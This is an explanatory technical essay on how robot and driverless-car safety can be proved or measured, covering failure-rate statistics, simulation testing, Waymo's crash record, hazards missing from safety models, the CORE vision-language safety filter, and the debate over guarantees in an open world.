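A guarantee that assumes workers obey the warning light is only as good as the evidence that they do. If the warehouse owner watches 10,000 trips and the aisle is always clear in time, a lapse that happens once in 20,000 trips would probably not have shown up yet. With the proof, the owner needs evidence that its premises hold rather than direct evidence that the cart is safe, but someone still has to collect that evidence.

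### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that something goes wrong on a trip, and suppose that the trips are independent and conditions stay the same. The chance of n trips without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record is very unlikely, so statisticians rule out every p for which the chance of such a record is below 5%. The largest p that remains satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

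For small p, this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or nearly 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that if n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

The owner's 10,000 clean trips therefore support a rate of at most 3 × 10⁻⁴. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million clean trips. At ten seconds per trip, that is 95 years of non-stop driving for one cart, or 35 days for a thousand carts.

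*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives an upper limit on the failure rate that also applies when some trials fail. The limit is the highest failure rate at which a test would still produce as few failures as were observed at least 5% of the time. For n trials, it is about 3/n with no failures, 4.7/n with one and 10.5/n with five.

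For a robot with a probabilistic guarantee,

chance of a crash ≤ δ + chance that at least one premise fails

On the dry floor, the cart's δ for a single moment was below 10⁻²⁹, so nearly all the risk comes from the assumptions. If the only evidence for them is 10,000 trips on which they all held, the chance that at least one assumption fails on a given trip could be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁴.

A proof can still save a lot of testing when its premises are easier to check than safety itself. A machine on a test bench can apply the cart's brakes thousands of times a day. Other premises need no trials because they follow from physics, such as the furthest the cart can slip in one step. A premise can also be wrong without causing a crash. The cart's usual feedback can handle slips of up to 3 cm, so an engineer who assumed a limit of 1 cm can learn of the mistake from a harmless 2 cm slip. Premises about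 people are harder to check, because no bench test shows what a driver in the next lane will do.

### Predicting drivers to one in a hundred million

In 2021, Cheng and colleagues asked how small a failure probability, δ, learned predictions of human drivers can support. A car that is safe with probability 0.999 over each ten-second plan will have a safety violation about every three hours. Using American crash statistics, they estimated that δ for human drivers is below 10⁻⁷. They conclude that robots among people need a δ below 10⁻⁸, or less than one violation in about 32 years of continuous driving. The lowest δ they found in published work on planning around people was 0.001, and for several kinds of model the lowest was 0.01 or 0.05.

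Cheng and colleagues tested the models on highD, a dataset of vehicle movements filmed by drones on German motorways. From the first two seconds of a ten-second recording, each model had to predict a region that would contain the vehicle's later path with probability 1 − δ. They made the task unrealistically easy. Every test case had close matches in the training data, so no situation was unfamiliar. They also gave the models each driver's intended lane. They counted only errors within a two-second window, because a real planner would have made a new plan by the end of it.

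The most popular model, which treats the variation between drivers as a bell curve, was reasonable for δ of 0.01 or more but highly inaccurate below that. Combining up to four bell curves did not help at low δ. Another common model assumes that drivers choose nearly the best action, with random errors, but in this test it reduces to the same bell curve. At five standard deviations, or a δ of roughly 10⁻⁷, the predicted region extended into the neighbouring lanes because a few drivers swerve unexpectedly. A planner that stayed out of this region could hardly drive alongside another car.

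In this test, quantile regression drew the smallest region that contained the required share of recorded paths, without assuming a bell curve. It did much better than the bell curve for δ above 0.1 but deteriorated rapidly below that, because at low δ few or no recorded paths fall outside the region to show where its edge should be. The smallest δ it could predict accurately was inversely proportional to the amount of data. If that trend continued, reaching 10⁻⁸ would require trillions of kilometres of driving. All the cars and trucks in the United States covered about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

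Cheng and colleagues used artificial data to separate the two problems. They fitted a bell curve to 10,000 random points and checked it against 10 million more from the same source. The predictions were accurate when the source was a bell curve. When they added uneven noise, points fell outside the predicted region about ten times as often as predicted at low δ. More training data did not help, because the assumed shape was wrong. Quantile regression, trained on a million points, was accurate only down to a δ of about 0.001.

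Engineers often reach very low failure rates through redundancy. If two independent sensors each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 times, both miss it once in 100 million. Cheng and colleagues argue that redundancy does not work for predicting people, because the predictions would not be independent. If a calm driver suddenly swerves, two programs predicting the driver's path are likely to both miss it.

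The figure of trillions of kilometres is less certain than the failure of the bell curve, because it comes from extending a straight line far beyond the data. It is also much higher than the estimate from the rule of three. At 100 km/h, 300 million ten-second recordings cover about 83 million km, which would be enough to check one fixed region, but quantile regression also has to learn the region's shape in each kind of traffic. A driver who leaves the predicted region does not necessarily hit anyone, so a δ of 10⁻⁸ for predictions is stricter than a collision rate of 10⁻⁸.

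Later methods have solved part of the problem. The conformal prediction method that Lindemann and colleagues published in 2022 does not assume a bell curve, but a δ of 10⁻⁸ would still require about 100 million recordings. Cheng and colleagues propose relying on rules that people follow, for example that a driver does not pretend to yield to a merging car and then speed up to hit it. Legal safety takes a similar approach but does not establish how often people break the rules.

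### Proving that the remaining risk is small

Instead of trying to prove a robot safe in every scenario, He and colleagues propose proving an upper limit on its residual risk, which they define as

residual risk = E[f(x)], with x drawn from P(x; φ, π)

Here x is a scenario, a whole sequence of events, and f(x) is 1 if the scenario ends in failure and 0 otherwise. P gives the probability of each scenario, which depends on the behaviour of the robot, φ, and of its surroundings, π. The average of f is the failure rate. Provable probabilistic safety means proving that this rate is below a threshold θ.

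The difficulty of such a proof depends on the threshold. For robots that handle objects, the threshold is 10⁻⁴ per item. An arm that picks an item every ten seconds can complete the necessary 30,000 picks without a failure in three and a half days, so counting is enough. Proving the aircraft threshold of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of flight. For driverless cars, He and colleagues cite 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", a crash rate that half the respondents in a survey found acceptable.

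He and colleagues name two obstacles, high dimension and rarity. A street scene depends on many variables, such as the position and speed of every road user, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does on a Hamilton-Jacobi grid. Failures are also so rare that nearly all the data come from uneventful trips, from which engineers can learn little about how failures happen. Engineers can often cope with one obstacle alone. They can calculate the probability of rare failures in simple systems, and machine learning handles many variables well when it has plenty of relevant examples. But robots in traffic or in homes face both obstacles at once.

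In their roadmap, engineers first identify scenarios in which they can prove that the robot never fails, then statistically estimate the risk only in the rest. Suppose a proof covers the cart whenever the floor is dry and the aisle is closed, which is true on 99.9% of trips. To keep the overall failure rate to 10⁻⁸, the cart can fail on at most one in 100,000 of the remaining trips. Supporting that rate takes 300,000 failure-free trials with a wet floor or an open aisle, instead of 300 million ordinary trials.

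The saving depends on the 99.9% figure being right and on trials that represent wet floors and open aisles as they really occur. He and colleagues show that dividing the scenarios this way reduces the error from having a finite number of runs, but not the errors in the simulation itself.

### Making rare failures common

Testers can make failures more common in a simulation and correct for it afterwards. The best-known method is importance sampling. Suppose the cart meets a patch of oil on one trip in a million and hits a rack on one in ten of those trips, so its failure rate is 10⁻⁷. Estimating that rate to within about 14% would take some 500 million ordinary simulated trips.

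Instead, the tester runs 1,000 trips and puts oil on half of them. About 50 end in a crash. Oil is now 500,000 times as common as in reality, so each crash counts as only 1/500,000 of a crash. The estimate is

50 / 500,000 / 1,000 = 10⁻⁷

with the same accuracy as 500 million ordinary trips.

Another method, splitting, divides the path to a failure into stages. The tester simulates trips until some carts have strayed 10 cm, then starts many new runs from those states to see how many reach 20 cm, and repeats this for 30 cm. If one run in a hundred gets through each stage, the failure rate is one in a million, and a few thousand runs per stage are enough for a rough estimate.

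He and colleagues also discuss extreme value theory, which uses near misses. Testers can measure the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. A crash corresponds to a time below zero, so testers can estimate how often crashes occur by fitting a curve to the shortest times. He and colleagues warn that the theory's assumptions may not hold in practice and that fitting the curve adds further errors.

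Importance sampling and splitting reduce the number of runs, but they still rely on a trusted model of the environment. If oil is actually present on one trip in 10,000, the cart's true failure rate is 10⁻⁵ and the estimate is 100 times too low. Sampling also can't produce events that nobody programmed into the model, such as a forklift dropping its load.

### When the simulator is slightly wrong

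The limits that Vincent and colleagues calculate apply to robots of any complexity because they use only the number of runs and failures. They rest on two assumptions: the runs are independent and identically distributed, and the simulator exactly represents the real robot and the uncertainty about its surroundings. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions never hold exactly, and work out what happens when the simulator is wrong.

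Suppose the cart fails on one in 10,000 simulated trips but five in 10,000 real ones. An upper limit on the failure rate, calculated from 10,000 simulated trips, is supposed to be high enough at least 95% of the time. Here it would be high enough to cover the real failure rate only about 26% of the time.

The remedy is to add a number α to the limit. α must be at least as large as the possible difference between the real and simulated failure rates. In tests that changed how much a simulated four-legged robot's starting state varied, the adjusted limit held with the promised confidence whenever the failure rate rose by no more than α.

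This remedy is of little use for the very low failure rates that concern Cheng and colleagues unless α is tiny. If the failure rate of real trips might be one percentage point higher than that of simulated ones, 10,000 clean simulated trips give an upper limit of 1.03%, and more runs cannot bring it below 1%. To support a rate of 10⁻⁸, the engineer must know that α is below 10⁻⁸. Measuring such a small difference directly would take hundreds of millions of real trips, which the simulator was meant to avoid.

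Choosing between several versions of a program also weakens the evidence. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of the cart's software, calculates a 95% limit for each and picks the version with the lowest. If all 20 are equally safe, the lowest limit is probably due to luck. Vincent and colleagues show that confidence in that limit can drop to 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To restore 95% confidence for the chosen version, the team needs about 99.7% confidence in each limit, so the rule of three becomes a rule of six.

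### What 271 million miles show

Driverless cars provide far more real-world data than most robots. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less frequent. The counts include every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

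Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is based on about 180 crashes, enough to put the true rate between roughly 0.58 and 0.78 with 95% confidence. The human rate is less certain because Waymo raised it to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes nationwide that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by insurers, compared the crash rates independently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. According to IIHS's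 *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they also had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

If the cars averaged 20 mph, they drove for nearly 5 billion ten-second periods and had an injury crash in about four of every 100 million. A large fleet can therefore measure rates close to the one that Cheng and colleagues demanded in 2021. But these rates are for the whole system, and a low crash rate does not show that the cars' predictions of other drivers are accurate to one in a hundred million.

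Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars have been safer than the average human driver on the streets where they operate. Gathering that evidence required no motion model, disturbance bound or list of hazards, and the record includes dangers that nobody had thought of. But it is an average over past trips, so it can hide a rare situation in which the car nearly always fails. A proof covers every situation that meets its premises, including those that have not happened yet.

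The record also provides little evidence about the rarest outcomes. Waymo states that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. By the rule of three, even 271 million miles without a fatal crash would show only that the rate is at most about 1.1 per 100 million miles. Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, using a safety case (a structured argument backed by test results) rather than these statistics.

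### A new software version or a new city

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions the data came from and those the robot operates in. It can make an old failure rate invalid. This rate, the residual risk, is the total frequency of the scenarios in which the robot fails. New software or a new vehicle can change which scenarios end in failure, and a new city changes how often each scenario occurs.

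Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few for each. If a new version drove a million miles without an injury crash, that would support a rate of at most 3 per million miles, barely better than the human rate of 3.77. Supporting the fleet's average of 0.67 would take about 4.5 million miles without an injury crash, and a version exactly as safe as the average would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so the miles would accumulate quickly, but the public would already have been exposed to the new version.

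He and colleagues conclude that engineers must verify a robot again after every update, since a single update can greatly change its behaviour. They suggest using importance sampling to keep up with the updates, but know of no effective solution already in use.

Results from one city can poorly predict results in another. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Applying the San Francisco reduction to Los Angeles would have predicted 0.25 injury crashes per million miles, but the actual rate was 0.86. In the IIHS comparison, which used a broader category of crashes, results ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Teoh and colleagues state that their results apply only to the driverless vehicles they studied.

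A failure rate measured in one place can still be used in another if someone shows how much the conditions differ. If the robot is unchanged and no scenario is more than twice as common in the new place, its failure rate there is at most twice the old one. For the warehouse cart, an engineer could compare two buildings by how often the floor is wet, how heavy the loads are and how often people enter the aisle.

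This argument fails for scenarios that are missing from the old data. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities without appreciable snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have noted that the cars are restricted to pre-mapped urban roads. Snow-covered streets are missing from that record, so they would be infinitely more common in a snowy city, and the old failure rate sets no limit on the failure rate there.

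## Hazards and safety rules the model leaves out

A proof's model can leave out whatever causes the harm, just as Waymo's record leaves out snow. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot asked to move a desk lamp. The robot has handled lamps and glassware before, but this time the lamp's cord is looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot lifts the lamp along a path that keeps its arm clear of everything else, but the cord tightens and drags the pitcher off the table.

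Suppose this robot's safe set contains every state in which the arm and the lamp stay at least 5 cm from other objects, and a proof shows that the arm stays inside a tube extending at most 1 cm from its planned path. The pitcher will still fall even if the arm stays inside that tube. Shrinking the tube to 1 mm would not help, because the fall isn't caused by the arm straying from its path. The state has no variable for the route of the cord, so the motion model can't predict that the pitcher will move.

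The same thing can happen in the warehouse. If loose plastic wrap from a pallet catches on the cart, the cart can pull boxes down behind it while driving exactly along the centre line, 30 cm from either rack.

### Quantities missing from the state

When a designer chooses the state variables by hand, the robot's software can track how uncertain a variable is even if the robot can't measure it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, call such a variable a known unknown. Many newer robots instead learn their state variables from camera images. If the images don't show some quantity, the learned state may not include it, which makes it an unknown unknown. The software then has no variable for that quantity, so it has no error estimate that could grow and serve as a warning.

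Kim and colleagues measured the effect with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. They trained one safety filter on colour images alone and another on colour and thermal images. Over 20 trials, the filter trained on both always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter failed 85% of the time.

An ordinary accuracy test could have hidden this problem. A simple classifier that used colour images to judge whether the wax was too hot was right 87% of the time. But when the safe and unsafe groups counted equally, its accuracy fell to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues therefore also used mutual information, the measure used earlier to find what a sensor rules out. They estimated that a colour image removed 22% of the uncertainty about overheating and a thermal image removed 80%.

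In another test, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. A camera can show a spill, but it can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that then caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper made that mistake only once.

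Kim and colleagues found that training with the extra sensor made the robot safer, though also more cautious, even when the finished robot had only a colour camera. Someone still has to realize that temperature or weight matters before adding a sensor for it. There are also some hazards that a robot's hardware can't detect. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that a robot with no sense of smell can't tell whether the milk it is about to serve has spoiled.

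### Rules nobody wrote down

Even if the state includes every relevant quantity, the safe set can still lack a rule that matters. Sinha and colleagues distinguish physical safety, which means avoiding a defined set of physical states, from semantic safety, which depends on what objects are and what people do with them. For example, a robot should not hand a whole blueberry to a one-year-old or leave a blanket on a space heater. The blueberry's position is not itself dangerous, and the harm may come well after the robot has finished its task.

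Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to write a rule for every such case. A home with 500 kinds of object has about 125,000 pairs of them. The lamp example involves three objects (the lamp, the cord and the pitcher), and there are over 20 million combinations of three. Nearly all are harmless, but an engineer would have to find the ones that aren't, and then consider how the danger of each depends on who is in the room.

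Tsai and colleagues use "open-world safety" to mean that a robot keeps meeting its stated safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, including when it can't finish its task. This is a weaker requirement than safety in every possible home. They consider only physical harm, and they assume that no faulty component can bypass the safety mechanism and that the robot has enough information, time and control to act safely. Their position paper reports no new experiments, and its household scenes are thought experiments. It describes three ways protection can fail even when every component works as designed.

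**Misread context.** In the lamp example, the robot may overlook the cord, or see it but fail to predict that pulling it will move the pitcher, or predict this but have no rule against it. Tsai and colleagues propose a test that keeps the request, the lamp and the pitcher the same and changes only whether the cord can pull the pitcher. A robot that does the same thing in both cases isn't using the fact that safety depends on. If a robot can't see where the cord runs, it should look from another angle or ask.

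Some robots already adjust to context of this kind. Tsai and colleagues describe experiments in which a filter restricted a robot arm differently when it carried a cup of water than when it carried a dry sponge. The same approach stopped a robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave. These filters work for the properties their designers or models represent, which may not include a cord around a handle.

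**Forgotten history.** A robot wipes up spilled paint with a dark cloth, and someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later, another person asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks the same with or without paint in it, so the robot can't tell from the current camera image whether the cloth is clean. It can't rely on a task record marked "cleaned" either, if the software wrote that record when the rinsing began.

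In control theory, a state is supposed to contain everything about the past that affects the future. Whether the cloth is clean therefore belongs in the state, and the robot must keep this information between tasks. Safety Chip, a program that tracks such rules while a robot acts, can reject an action that breaks one. However, Tsai and colleagues note that it relies on correct information about the world. They suggest keeping each restriction until the robot has verified that the same cloth is clean or an authorized person lifts it. This is sensible for paint, but a robot that often fails to get this verification would gradually run out of things it may use.

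A robot carrying a full container of water can have no safe action left when a person steps in front of it. Its usual stop, which works when the container is empty, would throw water at the person. A gentler stop would avoid both the collision and the spill if it began earlier. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted only 5.3 degrees.

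For a robot that brakes evenly from 1 m/s, those extra 0.14 seconds add about 7 cm to the stopping distance. A safe set calculated for the empty container would be 7 cm too large, even if the motion model and the brakes were perfect.

Tsai and colleagues treat these failures as violations of two requirements, validity and viability. Protection is valid if the rules in force fit the present situation and its history, and viable if the robot can still obey them. A robot can lose both through one mistake. If it discovers only at the last moment that the container is full, it corrects the rule but no longer has room to stop gently.

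### Letting the robot infer the rules

Ravichandran and colleagues try to extend a guarantee to places for which nobody has supplied a map or a list of rules. Their system, CORE, uses a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Such models learn from huge collections of pictures and writing, so they can often interpret a wet-floor sign or a row of cones in a building they have never seen. CORE works in four steps:

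1. The model examines the camera image and writes rules that combine an object with one of four spatial terms: on, near, around and between. It may mark the floor as safe to drive on, the area around a wet-floor sign as unsafe, and the gaps between a row of cones as unsafe.
2. A second program finds the pixels that belong to each object. For "around", it adds a margin of about 25 pixels on each side, and for "between" it fills in the area that the objects enclose.
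3. A depth camera projects these regions onto a grid of the floor with 20 cm squares. Each square keeps a count of safe and unsafe readings, and it belongs to the safe set if at least half of them are safe.
4. The function h gives the distance to the edge of that safe set, and a barrier-function filter limits how fast the robot may approach the edge.

With the settings Ravichandran and colleagues used, the robot may approach the edge at 25 cm/s when it is 1 m away. In their motion model, the software sets the robot's speed directly, so standing still is always a permitted command and the filter always has a solution. This simplification is reasonable for a slow robot, but they acknowledge that high-speed driving would need a more detailed model.

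CORE was tested in a simulated warehouse, hospital and outdoor residential area. In half of the 60 runs, an ordinary controller steered the robot towards a forbidden place, such as the far side of a line of cones or the space within a metre of a working forklift, and the robot succeeded if it stayed out. In the other half, the controller's route was safe, and the robot succeeded if the filter let it proceed.

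| Source of the rules | All 60 runs | Unsafe routes | Safe routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied by a person | 98.3% | 96.6% | 100% |
| CORE | 95.0% | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| General rules written before the run | 55.0% | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |

Obstacle avoidance scored 50.0% only because half the routes were already safe. It never prevented violations that didn't involve an obstacle. General rules did little better, because a language model that had not seen the place could identify only obvious hazards. CORE performed nearly as well as the version given the correct rules, so most of the benefit came from observing the scene.

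On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 runs, with the same rate on safe and unsafe routes. Obstacle avoidance again succeeded in 50.0%. In one of CORE's failures, the vision-language model wrote rules that were too strict and blocked a safe route. The other failures came from misidentified objects or from regions that the software put in the wrong place.

All of CORE's failures, in simulation and on the real robot, came from errors in the safe set given to the barrier-function filter, not from how the filter enforced it. Tsai and colleagues likewise conclude that a reliable filter can't protect against a relationship its rules don't capture. CORE's four terms describe where a robot may go, so they could not express the danger in the lamp example, which comes from what the lamp is attached to.

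### The theorem behind CORE

A barrier function needs to know where the unsafe regions are, so Ravichandran and colleagues had to account for hazards that the vision-language model misses. They start with a detection function m(r), a lower limit on the probability that one new observation detects a hazard at distance r. If observations are independent, the probability of missing that hazard k times in a row is at most

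(1 − m(r))^k

Now let r be the distance from the robot to the nearest hazard it has not detected. They define a danger score,

c/(r + ℓ)

where c and ℓ are positive numbers that the engineer chooses. With c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1 m, the score is 0.24 when the undetected hazard is 4 m away, 0.9 at 1 m and 10 when the robot reaches it.

The theorem states that the robot enters an undetected unsafe region with probability at most δ, at any time during its trip, if it gathers enough observations to keep the average score at or below

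(δ − γ) · c/ℓ

For δ = 0.1 and γ = 0, that limit is 1. The proof uses Ville's inequality, as in the gambler example. A score that starts at no more than 1 and does not rise on average has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10.

The number γ covers settings in which the detection function is wrong, for example because the model never recognizes a certain kind of warning sign. More observations don't help in these settings, so the theorem includes a share γ for them in the total allowed risk.

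Ravichandran and colleagues tested the vision-language model on 100 images from their own experimental set-up. It identified the unsafe regions correctly in 85% of them, a figure they lowered to 75% to allow for the small sample. At a top speed of 0.35 m/s and about three seconds per observation, the robot gets three observations while it covers 4 m. It misses a hazard on all three with probability 0.25³, or 1.6%. The theorem also counts the risk from hazards that the robot detects only when it is already close. They searched for a certificate that at least 90% of trips will be safe (δ = 0.1) and found one.

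### What the certificate depends on

This calculation relies heavily on the assumption that errors are independent across observations. A model that fails to recognize a sign from 4 m will probably fail again from 3 m, since the sign and the lighting are the same. Ravichandran and colleagues include γ in the theorem for this reason. Their main text describes giving γ a third of the allowed risk, but their appendix sets it to zero and calls this choice not conservative. If the model fails in a quarter of all settings however many observations it gets, the certificate holds only at δ = 0.25.

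By the same formula, the chance of missing a hazard in all of 14 independent observations is below 10⁻⁸. The robot could make that many observations by slowing to about 10 cm/s, but it seems unlikely that slowing down would make a 75% detector almost perfect.

Assuming that misses are independent can also make a less capable model seem safer. A smaller version of the vision-language model detected only 67% of the unsafe regions but took 2.2 seconds per image instead of 4.1. At the same robot speed, it gets five observations over 4 m, while the larger model gets two. If the misses were independent, the smaller model would miss a hazard in every observation with a probability of 0.4%, compared with 2.3% for the larger one, and so would seem nearly six times safer.

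Speed also affects the certificate. The three-second figure is lower than the 4.4-second average that Ravichandran and colleagues measured for the vision-language model in operation. At 4.4 seconds, the robot gets only two observations in 4 m of travel, and the chance of missing a hazard every time rises from 1.6% to 6%. The software also discards readings from less than 3 m away, because nearby objects block the camera's view of the scene. If the robot turns a corner and a wet-floor sign is 2 m ahead, the sign won't get onto the map in time. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the robot starts with a safe radius around it.

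Ville's inequality covers a whole trip only if the average score doesn't rise along the way, and each new hazard can raise it. Under the certificate's own assumptions, a robot that heads straight for seven separate hazards has about a 10% chance of missing at least one completely. The 90% guarantee therefore seems more reliable for a short trip past a few hazards than for a day's work.

The detection rate also describes only the first of CORE's four steps. On the real robot, most failures came from later steps, where the software found the wrong object or put its region in the wrong place. Counting failed runs can capture such errors, but there were few runs. In simulation, two of the 30 unsafe routes ended in a violation, which Ravichandran and colleagues take as support for the certificate. By the method used earlier for failure counts, the true rate could still be nearly 20%. The real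 robot had two failures in 15, so its true rate could be 36%.

Even if the certificate holds exactly, δ = 0.1 allows far more risk than safety engineers accept. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) gives one death in 100 million hours as an example of an acceptable risk for a lorry on a motorway. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because entering a forbidden region usually harms nobody. But if trips last a minute and only one entry in a million is fatal, a limit of one entry per ten trips would still allow 600 times as many deaths per hour as that target.

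A more basic limitation is that the calibration images came from the researchers' own test environments, while CORE is meant to work in places nobody has prepared for. The guarantee depends on the 75% detection rate measured in those environments, and nothing in the theorem shows that this rate carries over to a foundry or a children's ward. CORE replaces the assumption that an expert knows every rule with the assumption that a model detects hazards at a known rate. The experiments show that this makes the robot far more useful in a new building.

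### The dispute over proof in an open world

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world. A proof would have to cover hazards that no one described, so the robot would have to recognize every situation its model doesn't cover, which Dietterich considers impossible.

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018), which Dietterich co-wrote, reported that no algorithm could guarantee to detect unfamiliar categories under general assumptions. Detectors have improved a great deal since then, but in 2025 Dietterich still maintained that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty.

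In one experiment, Dietterich and a colleague trained a neural network to distinguish six categories of image and then showed it images from four others. Many of the unfamiliar images ended up among the familiar ones in the network's internal representation, because it had learned only the features it needed to tell the six categories apart. Those features may not separate a new category from the old ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many popular detectors share this flaw because they rely on a classifier trained only on familiar categories, and that there is no simple fix.

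*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) contains several theorems giving conditions under which no algorithm can learn to tell familiar from unfamiliar inputs reliably. Garov and Chaudhuri strengthened one of these theorems in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), showing that learning can be impossible even when the familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. The detector learns from only a finite number of familiar examples, and infinitely many boundaries fit them. If a cart's camera has recorded 1,000 images of dry floor, an image of a thin film of oil may still lie between two of them.

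The same paper also gives a condition under which this result doesn't hold. Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than some distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a recorded example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as it collects more examples. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the engineer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data often have helpful properties like this.

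Their theorem and Dietterich's argument are compatible. The theorem needs a distance measure that separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Distances between raw pixels do this poorly, so engineers measure distance in a network's internal representation. In Dietterich's experiment, that representation put many unfamiliar images very close to familiar ones. Detection can be proved once τ is given, but nobody knows how to guarantee τ for things no one has seen.

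Dietterich's conclusion holds for a proof that covers every possible hazard, but it is too strong if it means that every useful guarantee needs perfect self-knowledge. A cart that stops for anything solid in its path doesn't have to distinguish a ladder from an unfamiliar object. A probabilistic guarantee can also tolerate missed hazards if someone can set an upper limit on how often they occur, which is how CORE's theorem works. It is then difficult to show that the limit still holds in a new place.

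In another respect, the argument doesn't go far enough. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar objects would not flag the lamp, the cord and the pitcher, because all three are ordinary and only their arrangement is new. Most rooms contain some arrangement that no robot has seen before, so a detector that flagged every new arrangement would keep the robot from doing anything in most rooms.

Defenders of provable safety accept that an unlimited guarantee is out of reach. They usually want to prove something narrower, for example that a car never causes an accident as long as its sensors fail no more often than measured and other road users obey the law. They also try to shorten the list of assumptions. Dietterich does not object to this, and has suggested measuring progress by how far the assumptions shrink. Critics and defenders still disagree about how much such a proof is worth on a real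 road. Critics say the hard part is getting from a simplified model to actual traffic, with its slippery surfaces and unpredictable pedestrians. Defenders reply that engineers already measure how often sensors and brakes fail, and can use those rates in the proof.

A conditional proof can be valuable, as its defenders say, partly because it shows the operator what to check. But shortening the list of assumptions helps only if someone can check the new ones where the robot will work, so a short list can be worse than a long one. The assumption "No undescribed hazard is present" would make almost any robot provably safe, and nobody can verify it in a kitchen. "No ladder, pallet or person is in the aisle" is longer and rules out fewer hazards, but a warehouse worker can check it before every trip.

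Sinha and colleagues write that no training will cover every situation a robot may meet, but that this doesn't make safety hopeless. They want robots to recognize situations they can't handle. They also question whether the usual definition of "unfamiliar" still makes sense, because it is unclear what would count as outside the training data of a model that has learned from most of the internet. They conclude that developers have to build safety in from the start and keep working on it for as long as the robot is in use.

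Dietterich likewise treats safety as a control problem that never ends, in which the controllers are the people who build, maintain and regulate the machine. They have to find the hazards the model leaves out and revise the design, and budget cuts or staff losses can disturb that work just as slip disturbs the cart. The robot's records may not help them find these hazards. In one of Dietterich's examples, a car must stay at least 2 m from pedestrians. A pedestrian jumps out of its way, and the car's software reports no problem because it measured a gap of more than 2 m.

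## Operating limits, monitors and fallbacks

An operator who can't list every hazard can still keep part of a guarantee. They can restrict the robot to conditions in which the proof's premises are likely to hold, have software check those premises during operation, and keep a simpler action ready in case a premise fails. These measures all depend on noticing in time that conditions have changed.

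### Limiting where and when a robot works

An operational design domain is the set of conditions that engineers designed a robot to handle. For the cart, it could be driving in the aisle when the floor is dry, the load is at most 200 kg and nobody is there on foot. Such limits help only if someone can tell when the robot has crossed them. A scale can weigh the load before each trip, and a switch can show whether the gate is shut. It is harder to know that the floor is still dry, because something could spill after an inspection.

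According to Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), its driverless cars can operate on every type of road in a mapped part of California, at all speed limits, in rain and fog, and at any hour. The main exclusion is widespread snow or ice on the road. The document doesn't list construction closures as an exclusion, although Waymo may restrict its cars further around certain road features. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, its software should be able to bring it to a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere as safe as possible.

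On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that another tried to pass highway patrol cars slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it also paused freeway rides in its other markets. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways.

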